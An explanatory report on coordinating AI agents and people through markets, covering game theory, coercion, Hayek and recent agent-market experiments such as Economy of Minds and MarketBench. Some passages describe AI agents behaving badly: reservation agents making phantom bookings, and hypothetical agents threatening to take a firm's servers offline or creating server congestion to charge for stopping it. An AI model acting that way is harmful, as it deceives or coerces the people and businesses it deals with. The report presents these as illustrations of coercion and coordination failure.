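# Voluntary cooperation and market-like institutions for coordinating many AI and human agents

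## What does it mean to coordinate AI agents and people by voluntary cooperation?

In voluntary cooperation, many parties work together without anyone in command of them all. Each party joins an arrangement only when it expects to gain from it. People run much of their economic life this way, through sales, employment contracts and partnerships. Since the 1980s, some computer scientists have proposed coordinating software the same way, and this has become more practical now that AI systems negotiate, buy and carry out tasks for their users.

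In this report, an *agent* is a person, organisation or AI system that chooses actions to pursue goals. It often acts for someone else, its *principal*. For example, a purchasing program is an agent, and the company whose money it spends is its principal.

Suppose a logistics company's purchasing agent wants a traffic dataset worth 100 to the company, and a data firm can collect and clean it for 60. Both gain from a sale at any price between 60 and 100. At 75, for example, the buyer gains 25 and the seller gains 15. The two gains always add up to 40, the buyer's value minus the seller's cost. Economists call this sum the *surplus*, or the gains from trade, and the price only determines how it is divided. An outcome is *efficient* when it realises all the available surplus, so sales at 61 and 99 are equally efficient, and failing to trade wastes the full 40.

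A price of 110 would break the *participation constraint*, the requirement that no party expects to lose by taking part. Miller and Drexler (1988) write in *Comparative Ecology* that for both sides to want a trade, each must value what it receives more than what it gives. Meeting the constraint does not guarantee a deal. A buyer offered the dataset at 99 would gain 1 but may still refuse, perhaps because it will meet this seller every month and does not want 99 to become the usual price.

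Even this small sale depends on rules that neither party wrote. Someone has to own the data, a payment has to count as final, and a firm that delivers an empty file has to face some consequence. An *institution* is a set of such rules, which determine who may do what, who sees what, and what consequences each action has. It is *market-like* if it allocates tasks or resources through offers, bids, prices or contracts that parties may decline.

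### Orders, shared goals and deals

The obvious way to coordinate ten thousand agents instead of two is to use an *orchestrator*, a central system or person that assigns tasks to all the others. This can work well enough for a company that runs fifty copies of one model on its own servers, because the company knows what each copy can do and no copy has a separate interest to protect. At larger scale, the orchestrator has to track every agent's abilities and workload, messages to it pile up, and everything stops if it fails.

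Agents that share a goal can divide up work without a central assigner. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes how the computers, or nodes, in a network can do this. A node with a task to hand out, called the manager, broadcasts a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should include and a deadline. Idle nodes rank the announcements they receive and bid on one that suits them. The manager ranks the bids and awards the contract, and the winner may split the task and become a manager itself. Smith's simulated example was a network that maps vehicle traffic. Managers needed several types of sensor, well spread over an area, while sensor nodes looked for the nearest manager, and the bidding process took both preferences into account. This resembles a market, but the nodes don't gain or lose from the contracts. In the traffic example,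 a bid lists the node's position and sensors but no price. Because all the nodes are working on the same overall problem, they have no reason to exaggerate their abilities or hold out for better terms.

Owners with different interests, such as a shipping line, a port and an insurer, will not put their agents under one orchestrator unless they can agree on who runs it. They are also unlikely to agree on a common goal, because a fee that one saves is often income that another loses. If they make deals instead, they need to agree only on the terms of each exchange. Miller and Drexler's companion paper, *Markets and Computation* (1988), argues for markets as the basis of systems whose software runs across many machines and serves owners with different goals. It draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that prices let people use knowledge that no single planner holds.

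Deals also have *transaction costs*, which are the costs of finding partners, bargaining, and writing and enforcing agreements. For a small enough task, these costs cancel out the whole gain. *Markets and Computation* discusses Ronald Coase's 1937 question of why firms exist if the price mechanism coordinates production. Part of the answer is that people inside a firm can give instructions without negotiating and transfer goods without invoicing. Miller and Drexler therefore expected computational markets to consist of "islands of central direction in a sea of trade". Systems with many owners seem very likely to take this form. The port's agents, for example, can take orders from the port and bargain only with outsiders.

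### Why available gains can go unrealised

Two parties can fail to complete a deal even when both would gain from it. Miller and Drexler retell Hofstadter's story of two dealers who agree to swap goods by leaving bags in designated places. The dealers are strangers who will not meet at the exchange and will never deal again. Each reasons that he does better leaving his own bag empty, whatever the other does. If the other bag is full, he gets the goods for free, and if it is empty, he loses nothing. Both therefore leave empty bags, and no goods are exchanged.

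The political scientist Robert Axelrod assigned points to the possible outcomes of this situation for a series of computer tournaments. A player cooperates by filling the bag and defects by leaving it empty.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing only its own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either agent can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. If only one agent cooperates, that agent can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting too. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, because an agent that switches alone drops from 1 to 0. It is the only one, although each agent would rather have 3 than 1. A *social dilemma* is a situation like this, in which each agent does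 best by defecting, yet all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

Both dealers choose freely, yet they miss an outcome that both prefer. They can reach it if both agree in advance to an arbiter who fines any defector 3 points. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 2, which is less than 3, and defecting against a defector yields −2, which is less than 0, so each dealer does best by filling the bag whatever the other does. Any fine above 2 has this effect. Both dealers have reason to accept the arbiter, since the rule raises each dealer's payoff from 1 to 3, and if it works nobody ever pays the fine. The arbiter must be able to tell who cheated and collect the fine.

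With many agents, it is harder for those involved to see the trap. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine a Friday evening in 2027 when three competing reservation systems in San Francisco make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking. Tables stand empty in fully booked restaurants and hundreds of people cannot get dinner, though each system has pursued its objective flawlessly. The example shows why making each agent more competent need not help. Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean more than a deal between two parties. Most situations have several equilibria, some far better than others, and they define cooperation as the process by which a society selects the good ones and avoids the harmful ones. This can include competition, if it leads to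 a better equilibrium.

### What "voluntary" requires

A *voluntary exchange* is a deal that each party can refuse without ending up worse off than before the offer. *Gaming the Future* (Duettmann, 2024) uses a looser definition, in which an action is voluntary if it depends only on a player's own "internal logic", leaving the player free to engage or not. Duettmann argues that because people tend to consent only to what they expect to benefit them, voluntary interactions tend to bring a civilisation *Pareto improvements*, which are changes that make someone better off and no one worse off. Duettmann presents this as a rule of thumb, and it cannot be more than that, because expectations can be wrong and a deal can harm a third party who never agreed to it (an *externality*).

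The internal-logic definition also fails to rule out coercion, since a man who hands his wallet to a robber is acting sensibly on his own internal logic.

Suppose the data firm can sell the dataset to only one buyer. A second company, which values the data at 90, has offered 85, which would give the firm a gain of 25. The logistics company's agent then threatens to knock the firm's servers offline, at a cost to the firm of 50, unless it sells to the logistics company at 65. Refusing and selling to the second company would leave the firm at 25 − 50 = −25, while giving in would leave it at 65 − 60 = +5, so it gives in. Nothing in the signed contract looks wrong. Both sides agreed, the price lies between 60 and 100, and the sale is even efficient, because the data went to the company that values it most. Yet the firm is 20 worse off than if the message had never arrived. The threat shows up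 only when we compare the firm's outcome from refusing after the message (−25) with its position before it (+25).

Philosophers call that point of comparison the *baseline*. According to *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, most philosophical work focused on coercion since Robert Nozick's 1969 essay has explained it by how the victim's situation changes, typically relative to a baseline. It is difficult to say which baseline to use. Nozick compared a proposal with the normal and expected course of events. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, describes Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they were, but has only made them a poorer offer. Likewise, a data firm that raises its price from 70 last month to 90 today has taken nothing that belonged to the buyer.

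This suggests a baseline of rights, or what each party owns or is entitled to before any trade (its *endowment*). Such a baseline works well for the robber and the merchant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* describes a harder case, in which Smith offers to change his television habits, which Jones disapproves of, if Jones pays him. At least one theorist would call that coercive. Similarly, an AI agent might send heavy traffic to a shared server and offer to stop for a fee. The agent is selling something of its own if it was entitled to that capacity, but otherwise it is charging to end a nuisance, which it may have started in order to be paid. The payment is the same either way, so only the prior entitlement can distinguish the two cases. According to the encyclopedia's notes, Wertheimer thinks that several baselines are useful and that the choice among them depends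 on what is at issue. That may suit a court, which can hear the circumstances. Software agents that trade thousands of times an hour need written entitlements beforehand, and whoever writes them determines much of the outcome before trading starts.

Miller and Drexler proposed building property rights into the computer system itself. In their idealised market, the system makes theft impossible, so one program can obtain another's goods only by inducing it to trade. This does not prevent threats from outside the system, such as an attack on the servers that host it, and it does not settle who owns what at the start.

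A party with secure rights may still have no real option to refuse. For example, a worker with no savings and only one employer within reach may have to take the job. *Coercive Wage Offers* describes the dispute over whether this is coercion. Twentieth-century theories tied coercion to threats, and a job is an offer, so those theories imply that employers do not coerce workers into accepting employment. Some philosophers took this as a reason to rethink the theories and defended the possibility of coercive offers, but they have reached no consensus. A party with nothing to fall back on also gains from almost any deal, so it will accept a price that gives nearly all the surplus to the other side. Such an exchange meets the definition of voluntary, though many people would hesitate to call it free.

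Consent also requires adequate information. If the dataset is padded with duplicates and worth only 20, the buyer who paid 75 has lost 55 on a deal it expected to gain 25 from. Miller and Drexler call a transaction fraudulent when a producer uses false pretences to induce a consumer to pay for something undesired. They distinguish this from the case of a buyer who pays 75 and later finds the same data elsewhere for 70. That buyer could have done better but has still gained. Such trades are universal because knowledge is imperfect, so a standard that demanded full information would disqualify nearly every deal.

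### Where the idea comes from

Smith's protocol specified how agents announce, bid for and award tasks. Eight years later Miller and Drexler added owners and prices. They called their systems "agoric", after the Greek agora, a meeting and market place. In their sketch, the owners of machines charge programs for storage and processor time, the programs pass these costs on to whatever they serve, perhaps with a royalty added, and the final user pays. Encapsulation, the programming technique that stops one component from reading or altering the contents of another, is the counterpart of property rights. *Markets and Computation* says that there is no moral argument for the freedom or dignity of simple programs, and that leaving decisions to them makes sense only if prices lead them to serve the general interest.

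Miller brought the idea to a wider public in Duettmann, Miller and Peterson (2022), *Gaming the future*, which Duettmann later revised online. The book presents voluntary cooperation as a strategy for civilisation as a whole. Some future participants will have artificial minds, whose wants may be very alien to people. Parties that cannot agree on values, or even understand each other's, can still accept or decline an offer. The book's further hope, that AI systems much more powerful than people would keep trading with them, needs a separate argument. Duettmann grants that voluntarism makes cooperation possible but does not bring it about, and credits that to prices and property, which developed through thousands of years of institutional evolution.

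Cooperative AI, a research programme within computer science, starts from the strategic problem in the payoff table. Trivedi and colleagues count a 2020 paper by Dafoe and colleagues as part of this programme. They complain that the programme's insights remain peripheral while the main effort in AI goes into training models in isolation, with data and tests that do not react to what the models do. They want developers to test systems among other agents that adapt, and to design institutions along with the AI.

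People disagree about how much to expect from voluntary cooperation. Duettmann (2025), in *2. Skim the Manual*, would rely on markets and other decentralised arrangements, arguing that competitors in a market compete to cooperate better with everyone else. Trivedi and colleagues would design the institutions deliberately, because separate free choices are not guaranteed to produce a good equilibrium. Others doubt that markets protect people at all. The writer Scott Alexander, whom Duettmann quotes and disagrees with, finds the market "ruthless and exploitative" for the same reasons that nature is brutal.

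## How can prices coordinate agents who do not know each other's plans?

Friedrich Hayek's case for markets, which Miller and Drexler applied to software, starts from the fact that knowledge in a real economy is scattered among many people, and nobody has all of it. If one mind knew everybody's preferences, resources and techniques, Hayek wrote in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), finding the best use of those resources would be a matter of pure logic. Much of this knowledge concerns a particular time and place. One of Hayek's examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling the otherwise empty holds of tramp steamers. A planning office could hardly do this from statistics, because the ship would have sailed before the statistics were compiled.

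Hayek argued that prices let people coordinate with very little knowledge of each other's circumstances. Suppose a tin mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for tin. Either event raises the price of tin, and manufacturers will use less of it because of the higher price, without needing to know the cause.

The same thing can happen with computing. Suppose four companies each want to rent a server for an hour tonight, and the hour is worth 9, 7, 4 and 3 to them. Three servers are available. At a price of 3.50, the jobs worth 9, 7 and 4 run, and the job worth 3 waits. Then one server breaks down. Three buyers now want the two remaining servers, so the price rises above 4, and the owner of the job worth 4 postpones it without knowing whether a server failed or a new customer appeared. An orchestrator could make the same decision, but it would have to know what each job is worth,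 and every owner would have a reason to exaggerate.

The price also leaves out useful information, such as how long an outage will last. Tonight's price may be 5 whether the server will be back in an hour or the data centre has burned down, but the owner should probably wait in the first case and look elsewhere in the second. A price for tomorrow's hours would help the owner decide, if somebody quotes one.

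### When market prices leave no gains behind

Hayek described how an economy adjusts to news, and the *first welfare theorem* describes the equilibrium where that adjustment ends. A *competitive equilibrium* is a set of prices at which every buyer and seller does as well as it can given those prices, and supply equals demand for every good. The theorem, which Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved in general form in 1951, states that under certain conditions no Pareto improvement on such an equilibrium is possible. In the server example, before the breakdown, this means the three hours go to the three most valuable jobs, for a total value of 20.

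To prove this, suppose a planner found an arrangement that made one agent better off and nobody worse off. At the market prices, that agent's new bundle of goods must cost more than the agent could afford, or it would have bought the bundle already. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one, since otherwise they could have bought it and had money left over for something more. Together, the new bundles cost more than everything the economy owns or can profitably produce at those prices, so the planner cannot supply them.

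Each condition closes a gap in this argument:

- **Complete markets.** Everything that people care about has a price, including goods delivered later or only if some event occurs. An hour tomorrow on condition that the broken server is still down would need its own price.
- **Price-taking.** No agent is large enough to move prices. Suppose one company owns all three servers, has no running costs and must charge everyone the same. It earns 12 by selling three hours at 4, and 14 by selling two hours at 7, so it leaves a server idle while a job worth 4 waits.
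- **No externalities.** If the job worth 4 floods the network and costs its neighbours 6, its owner still gains 0.50 by paying 3.50 for the hour. Everyone together is 2 worse off than if the hour had gone unused.

The standard proof also assumes that buyers know what they are buying. No real market meets all of these conditions, and economists mostly use the theorem to work out what has gone wrong in a particular market. Even where the conditions hold, an agent that starts with nothing to sell may end with nothing. The theorem does not show that trading will ever reach the equilibrium.

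### Markets inside software

In another 1988 paper, Drexler and Miller worked out trading rules for processor time and memory. A program that needs processor time sets an opening bid and a rate at which the bid will rise, and the highest current bid wins the next slice of time. A program with urgent work can set a fast rise, while one that can wait usually pays less by setting a slow rise. The slow bid still climbs for as long as the program waits, so it will get its turn. For storage, each object in memory pays rent to the machine's owner and collects fees from the programs that still use it. When no program pays for an object, it can't pay its rent and the machine deletes it. This lets machines with different owners free unneeded memory without a central program that tracks what everyone is using.

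Michael Wellman turned the welfare theorem into a method of computation, which he called *market-oriented programming* (1993). The designer describes a problem as a small artificial economy, computes its equilibrium prices and reads the solution off the resulting trades. Wellman's main test was routing cargo over a network that became more expensive as it filled up. With only shippers in the economy, each took its own cheapest route and ignored the congestion it caused for others. This externality made the total cost higher than necessary. Wellman then added carriers that sold space on each link at a price reflecting the extra congestion, and the equilibrium matched the cheapest overall plan.

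Wellman's agents followed rules that he wrote for them. Eric Baum wanted the agents to improve, and his *Hayek machine* (1999) used an economy to select them. Its agents were simple rules, each with a condition and an action, that worked in a simulated world of stacked blocks. The highest bidder bought control of this world from its current owner, moved some blocks and sold control to the next bidder. John Holland had used a similar chain of payments, the *bucket brigade*, in the 1980s. Baum insisted that property rights be enforced and that no trade create or destroy money, so that an agent could make money only by earning a reward from outside or by leaving the blocks in a state that another agent would pay for. The system removed agents that ran out of money. Given intermediate rewards and some simple features of the world, it learned to solve block-stacking problems of arbitrary size.

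### Economy of Minds

Language models have made it possible to repeat Baum's experiment with far more capable agents. Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, gave all their agents the same underlying model and left its parameters unchanged during training. The agents differ only in their written instructions, or prompts, and in their bids and wealth. Training works as follows:

1. Each agent has a trigger, a prompt that makes the model judge from the current state of the task whether this agent should act.
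2. The highest bidder among the agents with a positive trigger wins the right to act. Each agent keeps one fixed bid for life.
3. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, or to "the house" if it is the first. It then acts, and a new auction starts from the new state.
4. When the task ends, the last agent to act collects the reward.
5. At intervals every agent pays rent, and the system deletes agents that have run out of money.
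6. New agents fill the gaps. Some are mutations of the richest agent's prompt (*exploitation*), and others are corrected versions of failed agents (*exploration*). A newcomer's bid is slightly above the highest rival bid in the first auction it can enter, so it gets at least one trial.

Suppose a planner, an executor and a verifier bid 2, 5 and 8 for successive steps of a mathematics problem, and the correct answer earns 10.

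| Agent | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 2 to the house | 5 from the executor | 3 |
| Executor | 5 to the planner | 8 from the verifier | 3 |
| Verifier | 8 to the executor | 10 as the reward | 2 |

The profits add up to 8, which is the reward minus the 2 that went to the house. The planner earns its share without receiving the reward, because the executor paid for the state the planner left behind. If the answer is wrong, the verifier loses 8 while the other two still make 3 each. The verifier needs four in five of these problems to come out right to break even, and if fewer do, it eventually goes bankrupt. An executor that has lost its only buyer then loses 5 on each problem, so losses pass back along the chain as profits did.

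Over time this should push bids towards what each step is worth. Qi and colleagues prove a version of this for situations that keep recurring, with stable payoffs and a steady chance that a good newcomer arrives. In the long run, the highest bid among surviving agents never exceeds what the best available agent can expect to earn, and it falls short by no more than the small premium that newcomers add. For example, if the verifier gets nine problems in ten right, its step is worth 9. If it bids 8, an equally good newcomer can bid 8.10 and still profit. An agent that bids 9.50 for the same work loses money until the system removes it.

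Economy of Minds is less like a market than its name suggests. Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, object that its agents are not economic actors, since they do not adjust their participation to their own advantage. An agent acts when its trigger fires, at a bid it did not choose, and cannot refuse a bad price. The system uses the payments to select which prompts to keep. It therefore tests whether prices can carry information and has little to do with consent.

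Qi and colleagues ran it on five tasks. In most of them, they gave each agent only part of what the task requires, such as one of four tools or a short output limit. They compared the population with "complete" agents that had no such restrictions and with several other methods.

| Task | Economy of Minds | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH, with Llama-3.1-8B) | 43.9% mean, 57.0% best run | Complete agent 51.9% |
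| Financial research | 52.5% mean, 65.0% best run | Complete agent 45.0%; debate among agents 50.0%; GEA, in which complete agents share experience and evolve, 50.0% |
| Scientific research | 8.5% mean, 20.0% best run | GEA 1.8% mean, 5.0% best run |
| Mapping neural networks onto a chip (energy × delay, lower is better) | 39.3 | Complete agent 43.1; DOSA, a specialised method, 80.2 |
| Routing data between clouds (cost, lower is better) | 673 mean, 657 best run | OpenEvolve, an evolutionary coding agent, 930; repeated multi-agent attempts without evolution, 999 |

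In training, selection by wealth nearly tripled the accuracy of a group of handicapped agents on MATH, from 15.9% to a mean of 43.9%. The paper's headline figure of 57.0% is higher than the 51.9% for one unrestricted agent, but it comes from the best run. The mean is 8 points below the unrestricted agent and appears only among the paper's ablations (tests that remove or change one part of the system). The 51.9% is also a published figure for the model, not a result from the same experiment. The runs therefore do not show that the group beats one unrestricted agent at mathematics.

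The averages favor the economy more on the other tasks, but two of the test sets are tiny. The financial test has 20 questions, so the economy's 7.5-point lead over the complete agent amounts to one and a half questions. The scientific test also appears to have 20 questions. If so, the headline 20.0% means four correct answers in the best run, compared with one for GEA.

On the financial task, removing exploration lowered mean accuracy from 52.5% to 26.0%, and removing exploitation instead lowered it to 33.5%. Removing auctions lowered it only to 48.0%, a difference of about one question. This suggests that most of the gain comes from breeding better prompts and that the bidding adds a little. On MATH, performance also depended on the size of the payments. Multiplying the rent by ten, cutting the reward to a fifth or quadrupling the reward each lowered the mean, to between 39.0% and 41.8%.

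In the scientific runs, for example, one executor began with four general instructions, such as to show its algebra and track units. After five generations of breeding, its prompt had eight, including to compare the number of equations with the number of unknowns before starting and to substitute the result back at the end. This executor's descendants accounted for nine of the eleven successful training episodes.

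None of these comparisons is between the economy and an orchestrator in charge of the same agents. Qi and colleagues argue that a central coordinator becomes a bottleneck as the number of agents grows, but they do not test this.

### Could an orchestrator do better?

The Polish economist Oskar Lange wrote in 1967 that a computer could solve the equations of supply and demand in less than a second, which made the market look like an old-fashioned calculating device. AI strengthens Lange's case for planning. A planner can now have enormous computing power and can read text as well as numbers. Copies of one model can share everything they learn, so much of what Hayek thought of as local knowledge might stop being local. An orchestrator can also assign a task directly, which avoids having twenty agents study it and draft bids when only one will do it.

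Bidding can be worth that cost if the bidders have information that the orchestrator lacks. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) shows this with a simple model. Suppose a finished task is worth 10. A cheap agent costs 1 per attempt and can solve half of all tasks, while an expensive one costs 4 and can solve 80%, independently of the first. Always using the cheap agent yields 4 on average (5 − 1), as does always using the expensive one (8 − 4) or running both on every task (9 − 5). Now suppose that each agent can tell in advance whether it can solve a given task, and bids only if it can. The cheap agent takes half the tasks at a gain of 9 each, the expensive one takes another 40% at a gain of 6 each, and neither attempts the rest. The average rises to 6.9.

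All of the extra 2.9 comes from the agents' knowledge of themselves. An orchestrator with the same knowledge would do equally well, and a market whose bidders lack that knowledge would have no advantage.

Fradkin and Krishnan found that current models are mostly poor at predicting their own success and token use. They gave six models 93 real software faults to repair and asked each model beforehand how likely it was to succeed and how many tokens (the units of text a model processes) it would use. The models' success rates were between 75% and 81%, but their average forecasts ranged from 61% to 93%. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 forecast better than someone who quoted the average success rate every time. The token estimates were worse. Gemini 3 Pro Preview estimated about 1,800 tokens per task and used about 56,000.

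Errors of this size decide who gets the work. Fradkin and Krishnan computed each model's break-even bid from its own forecast:

break-even bid = (token cost + penalty × (1 − *p*)) / *p*

Here *p* is the stated chance of success, and the penalty for failure is $2. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 both repaired 80.6% of the faults. If an attempt costs 10 cents, the correct bid at that success rate is about 61 cents. The bid is 26 cents at Gemini's average forecast of 92.9%, and $1.32 at GPT-5.2's average of 63.2%. In the simulation, each model bid alone against a random price limit between $0 and $1. Gemini won 85% of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5%, although both had repaired the same share of faults.

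Fradkin and Krishnan also ran a market and a central router on the same 50 tasks with the same six models. The router was a single call to GPT-5.2-pro, which read the task descriptions and summaries of each model's reputation and assigned the work. The models solved 27 tasks under the router and 23 under the market, or 28 under the market when each bidder first received a summary of its own track record. An earlier run of the plain market had reached 29, so chance alone can change the result by six tasks, and the results don't show which method is better. As a rough measure of overhead, that earlier run used a third more tokens than assigning every task to GPT-5.2, partly because several models inspected each task before bidding and partly because of second attempts.

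Overhead matters more when tasks are small. *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) describes a market of 25 agents with different models and skills that post tasks, bid on them, do the work and pay each other. In the April version, titled *When Agent Markets Arrive*, the agents ended with 3.2 times the wealth they had when each did its own tasks. This comparison does not show how an orchestrator would have done. Each contract also bundled ten units of work to keep the cost of doing the work well above the cost of deciding who should do it. Without the bundling, agents went bankrupt. Buyers were also poor judges of quality. Among work that scored below half marks, payment was only weakly related to quality (a correlation of 0.16).

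The best result for markets so far comes from Gemp and colleagues. They attached a small neural network to each agent and trained it to bid based on what the agent's work had earned, rather than on the model's self-assessment. In their news task, agents with access to separate document collections gather evidence, and another agent writes the answer. The market succeeded on 73.4% of questions, compared with 48.4% for a single central agent using the same model and 78.8% for one using a much stronger model.

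| | Success | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Central agent, same model | 48.4% | 0.035 cents |
| Market | 73.4% | 0.102 cents |
| Central agent, stronger model | 78.8% | 1.06 cents |

The market thus cost three times as much as the central agent with the same model and a tenth as much as the central agent with the stronger model. Nearly half of the market's cost went on a central model that rated how relevant each agent was to the current question, so the market still relied on some central planning. The result also depended heavily on how the agents learned to bid. With another standard learning method, the market's success rate was 40.0%, below that of the central agent. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require two facts from different paragraphs, the market and the same-model central agent tied at about 85%, but the market cost eight times as much.

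It is hard to say how much of the 25-point lead on the news task is due to prices, because the bidders had learned from experience, while the central agent used ReAct, a method of prompting a model to alternate between reasoning and acting. Markets and planners can differ in what their agents know as well as in who decides, and *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) repeats a criticism that most comparisons of multi-agent systems do not separate the effects of these two differences. A fair test would give a central agent the same training, documents and budget as the bidders.

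Gemp and colleagues also found that the price-taking condition matters. Suppose that, in the earlier mathematics example, the verifier is the only possible buyer of the executor's work and is free to choose its bid. It can offer 0.10 instead of 8. The executor, which paid 5, loses 4.90 and soon goes bankrupt, leaving the planner without a buyer too. In a simulated chain of translators with one agent for each pair of languages, the whole market failed in the same way. With four competitors for each pair, all the bidding methods they tried succeeded. Under perfect competition, however, identical agents bid their profits down to zero and then have no positive reason to take part, so the market needs rivals that are similar but not identical.

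### Knowledge that nobody has written down

More computing power helps a planner only with information that reaches it. Fradkin and Krishnan raise the objection to agent markets that there are few leading models and whoever runs them can observe them directly. They reply that, besides its model, an agent has tools, private data and instructions from its owner. An outside planner sees little of these, and the owner might not want to reveal them.

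A planner could not collect some knowledge even if everyone who held it were willing to share it. Hayek wrote of knowledge that "by its nature cannot enter into statistics". An experienced foreman, for example, may sense that a crane is about to jam without being able to say how he knows. The philosopher Michael Polanyi later called this *tacit* knowledge. Similarly, a traveller may work out what an hour of her time is worth only when she has to choose between a slow train at 40 and a fast one at 55, so a planner would have had nothing to collect beforehand. This seems to me the strongest argument against central planning by AI, because no amount of computation would solve the problem.

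A planner could respond by offering people choices with prices attached and watching what they pick. Lange proposed something close to this in the 1930s, in which a planning board would raise the price of whatever was in shortage and lower the price of whatever was in surplus. Such a board would not need to know in advance what people want, but it would depend on prices and free choices much as a market does.

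Markets may also miss what people want when AI agents trade for them. If the traveller leaves the booking to an AI agent, it has to choose between 40 and 55 with no more access to her unformed preference than a planner would have. It guesses from her past trips and a few instructions. It could ask her each time, but then she might as well book the ticket herself. The foreman's feeling about the crane likewise affects the market only if he can adjust the port agent's bid. The resulting prices combine the agents' guesses about people, which may be no better than the models' forecasts about themselves.

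A personal agent's bad guess affects only one traveller, who can overrule it or switch to another agent, while a planner's bad guess can affect everyone. This protection weakens if a few models act for most buyers, because a traveller who switches agents may get the same guess.

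## Which trading rules turn possible gains into actual trades?

Traders can't get near the equilibrium of the first welfare theorem until someone decides who may make an offer, who sees it and when it becomes a deal. *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested how much these choices matter by putting the same language-model agents into the same small market under five trading rules.

### One market under five rules

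The market has four buyers and four sellers, and each can trade one unit per period. A unit is worth 100, 90, 70 and 50 to the buyers and costs the sellers 30, 45, 65 and 85. The largest possible surplus comes from matching the highest value with the lowest cost, then the next highest with the next lowest, and stopping when the cost exceeds the value. The first three pairs gain 70, 45 and 5, while the fourth would lose 35, so the efficient outcome is three trades with a total surplus of 120. Any single price from 65 to 70 would produce these trades, because the third seller won't accept less than 65 and the third buyer won't pay more than 70.

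More trades can produce less total surplus. Suppose buyers who value a unit at 100, 90, 70 and 50 trade with sellers whose production costs are 85, 65, 45 and 30, respectively. All eight traders gain, but the total surplus is only 85 because the trades include the buyer who values the unit at 50 and the seller who needs 85 to produce it.

Each agent knew its own value or cost and saw the public history of earlier periods. The rules were as follows:

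- **Call market.** Everyone submits one sealed bid or ask. The software matches the highest bid with the lowest ask, then the next pair, for as long as the bid is at least as high as the ask. The price is the midpoint.
- **Continuous double auction.** Agents arrive one at a time in random order. Each can accept the best standing offer, post one of its own or pass.
- **Posted offers.** Sellers post prices, and then all buyers simultaneously choose one seller or pass.
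- **Posted bids.** Buyers post prices, and sellers choose.
- **Bilateral bargaining.** The software pairs buyers and sellers at random. Each names one price, and they trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask.

The table shows the share of the 120 that the agents realised.

| Rule | All models | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Trades per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
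| Call market | 88.6% | 98.2% | 92.3% | 63.8% | 100.0% | 2.55 |
| Continuous double auction | 71.5% | 89.1% | 80.4% | 81.4% | 35.2% | 2.42 |
| Posted offers | 66.5% | 74.8% | 68.2% | 54.8% | 68.2% | 1.52 |
| Posted bids | 66.2% | 85.8% | 68.0% | 51.1% | 59.8% | 1.41 |
| Bilateral bargaining | 56.4% | 57.1% | 54.4% | 33.2% | 81.0% | 1.91 |

In the call market, software matches bids with asks, and an agent only has to bid near its value. Trades still fail when the buyer bids too far below its value and the seller asks too far above its cost. If the third buyer bids 66 and the third seller asks 68, they miss a gain of 5. That gain is only 4% of the surplus, so the call market must also have missed some larger gains, mostly with Claude.

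Posted prices lose trades because agents choose simultaneously. Several buyers can pick the same low-priced seller, who has one unit, while other sellers are left with no customer. The side that posted prices also gave away most of the surplus, apparently because the agents named prices attractive enough to be sure of a taker. Buyers kept 83.7% of the surplus when sellers posted and 14.3% when buyers posted. With these models, a designer who chooses which side posts therefore also chooses which side gets most of the surplus.

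The continuous double auction produced nearly as many trades as the call market, but the average trade was worth about 35 instead of 42, so some trades went to buyers with lower values or sellers with higher costs. For example, if the seller with a cost of 85 arrives first and asks 90, and the buyer with a value of 100 accepts, they share a gain of 15, and the seller with a cost of 30 loses the best customer. Agents also bid further below their values, and asked further above their costs, than in the call market.

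Under bilateral bargaining, random pairing limits the surplus agents can achieve. If every pair with something to gain made a deal, the average surplus across all possible pairings would be 101.25, or 84% of the maximum. The agents realised 56.4%, so random pairing accounts for about 16 points of the shortfall and failure to agree for another 28. Gemini came close to the 84% ceiling. Prices in completed trades were closer to the 65–70 band than under any other rule, so someone who looked only at prices would have thought this market was working well.

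The experiment is small, with one set of values and costs, ten markets of five periods for each combination of model and rule, and no money at stake. The continuous double auction was Claude's best rule and Gemini's worst, so the ranking of rules depends on the model. The results are good evidence that the choice of rule matters, but weaker evidence that call markets are generally best.

### How much of the work do the rules do?

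In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced human traders with programs that made random offers in a continuous double auction. Each buyer's program picked a price between zero and its value, and each seller's program picked one between its cost and an upper limit. The programs had no memory and did not try to make a profit, yet they realised close to 100% of the surplus.

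Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, recalls that the programs began because students in a course on program trading wanted to compete against a program of their teacher's. The trading strategy was one line of code. Twelve copies realised about 99% of the surplus, virtually the same as the students had achieved by hand. Gode and Sunder suspected a bug and spent months looking for it.

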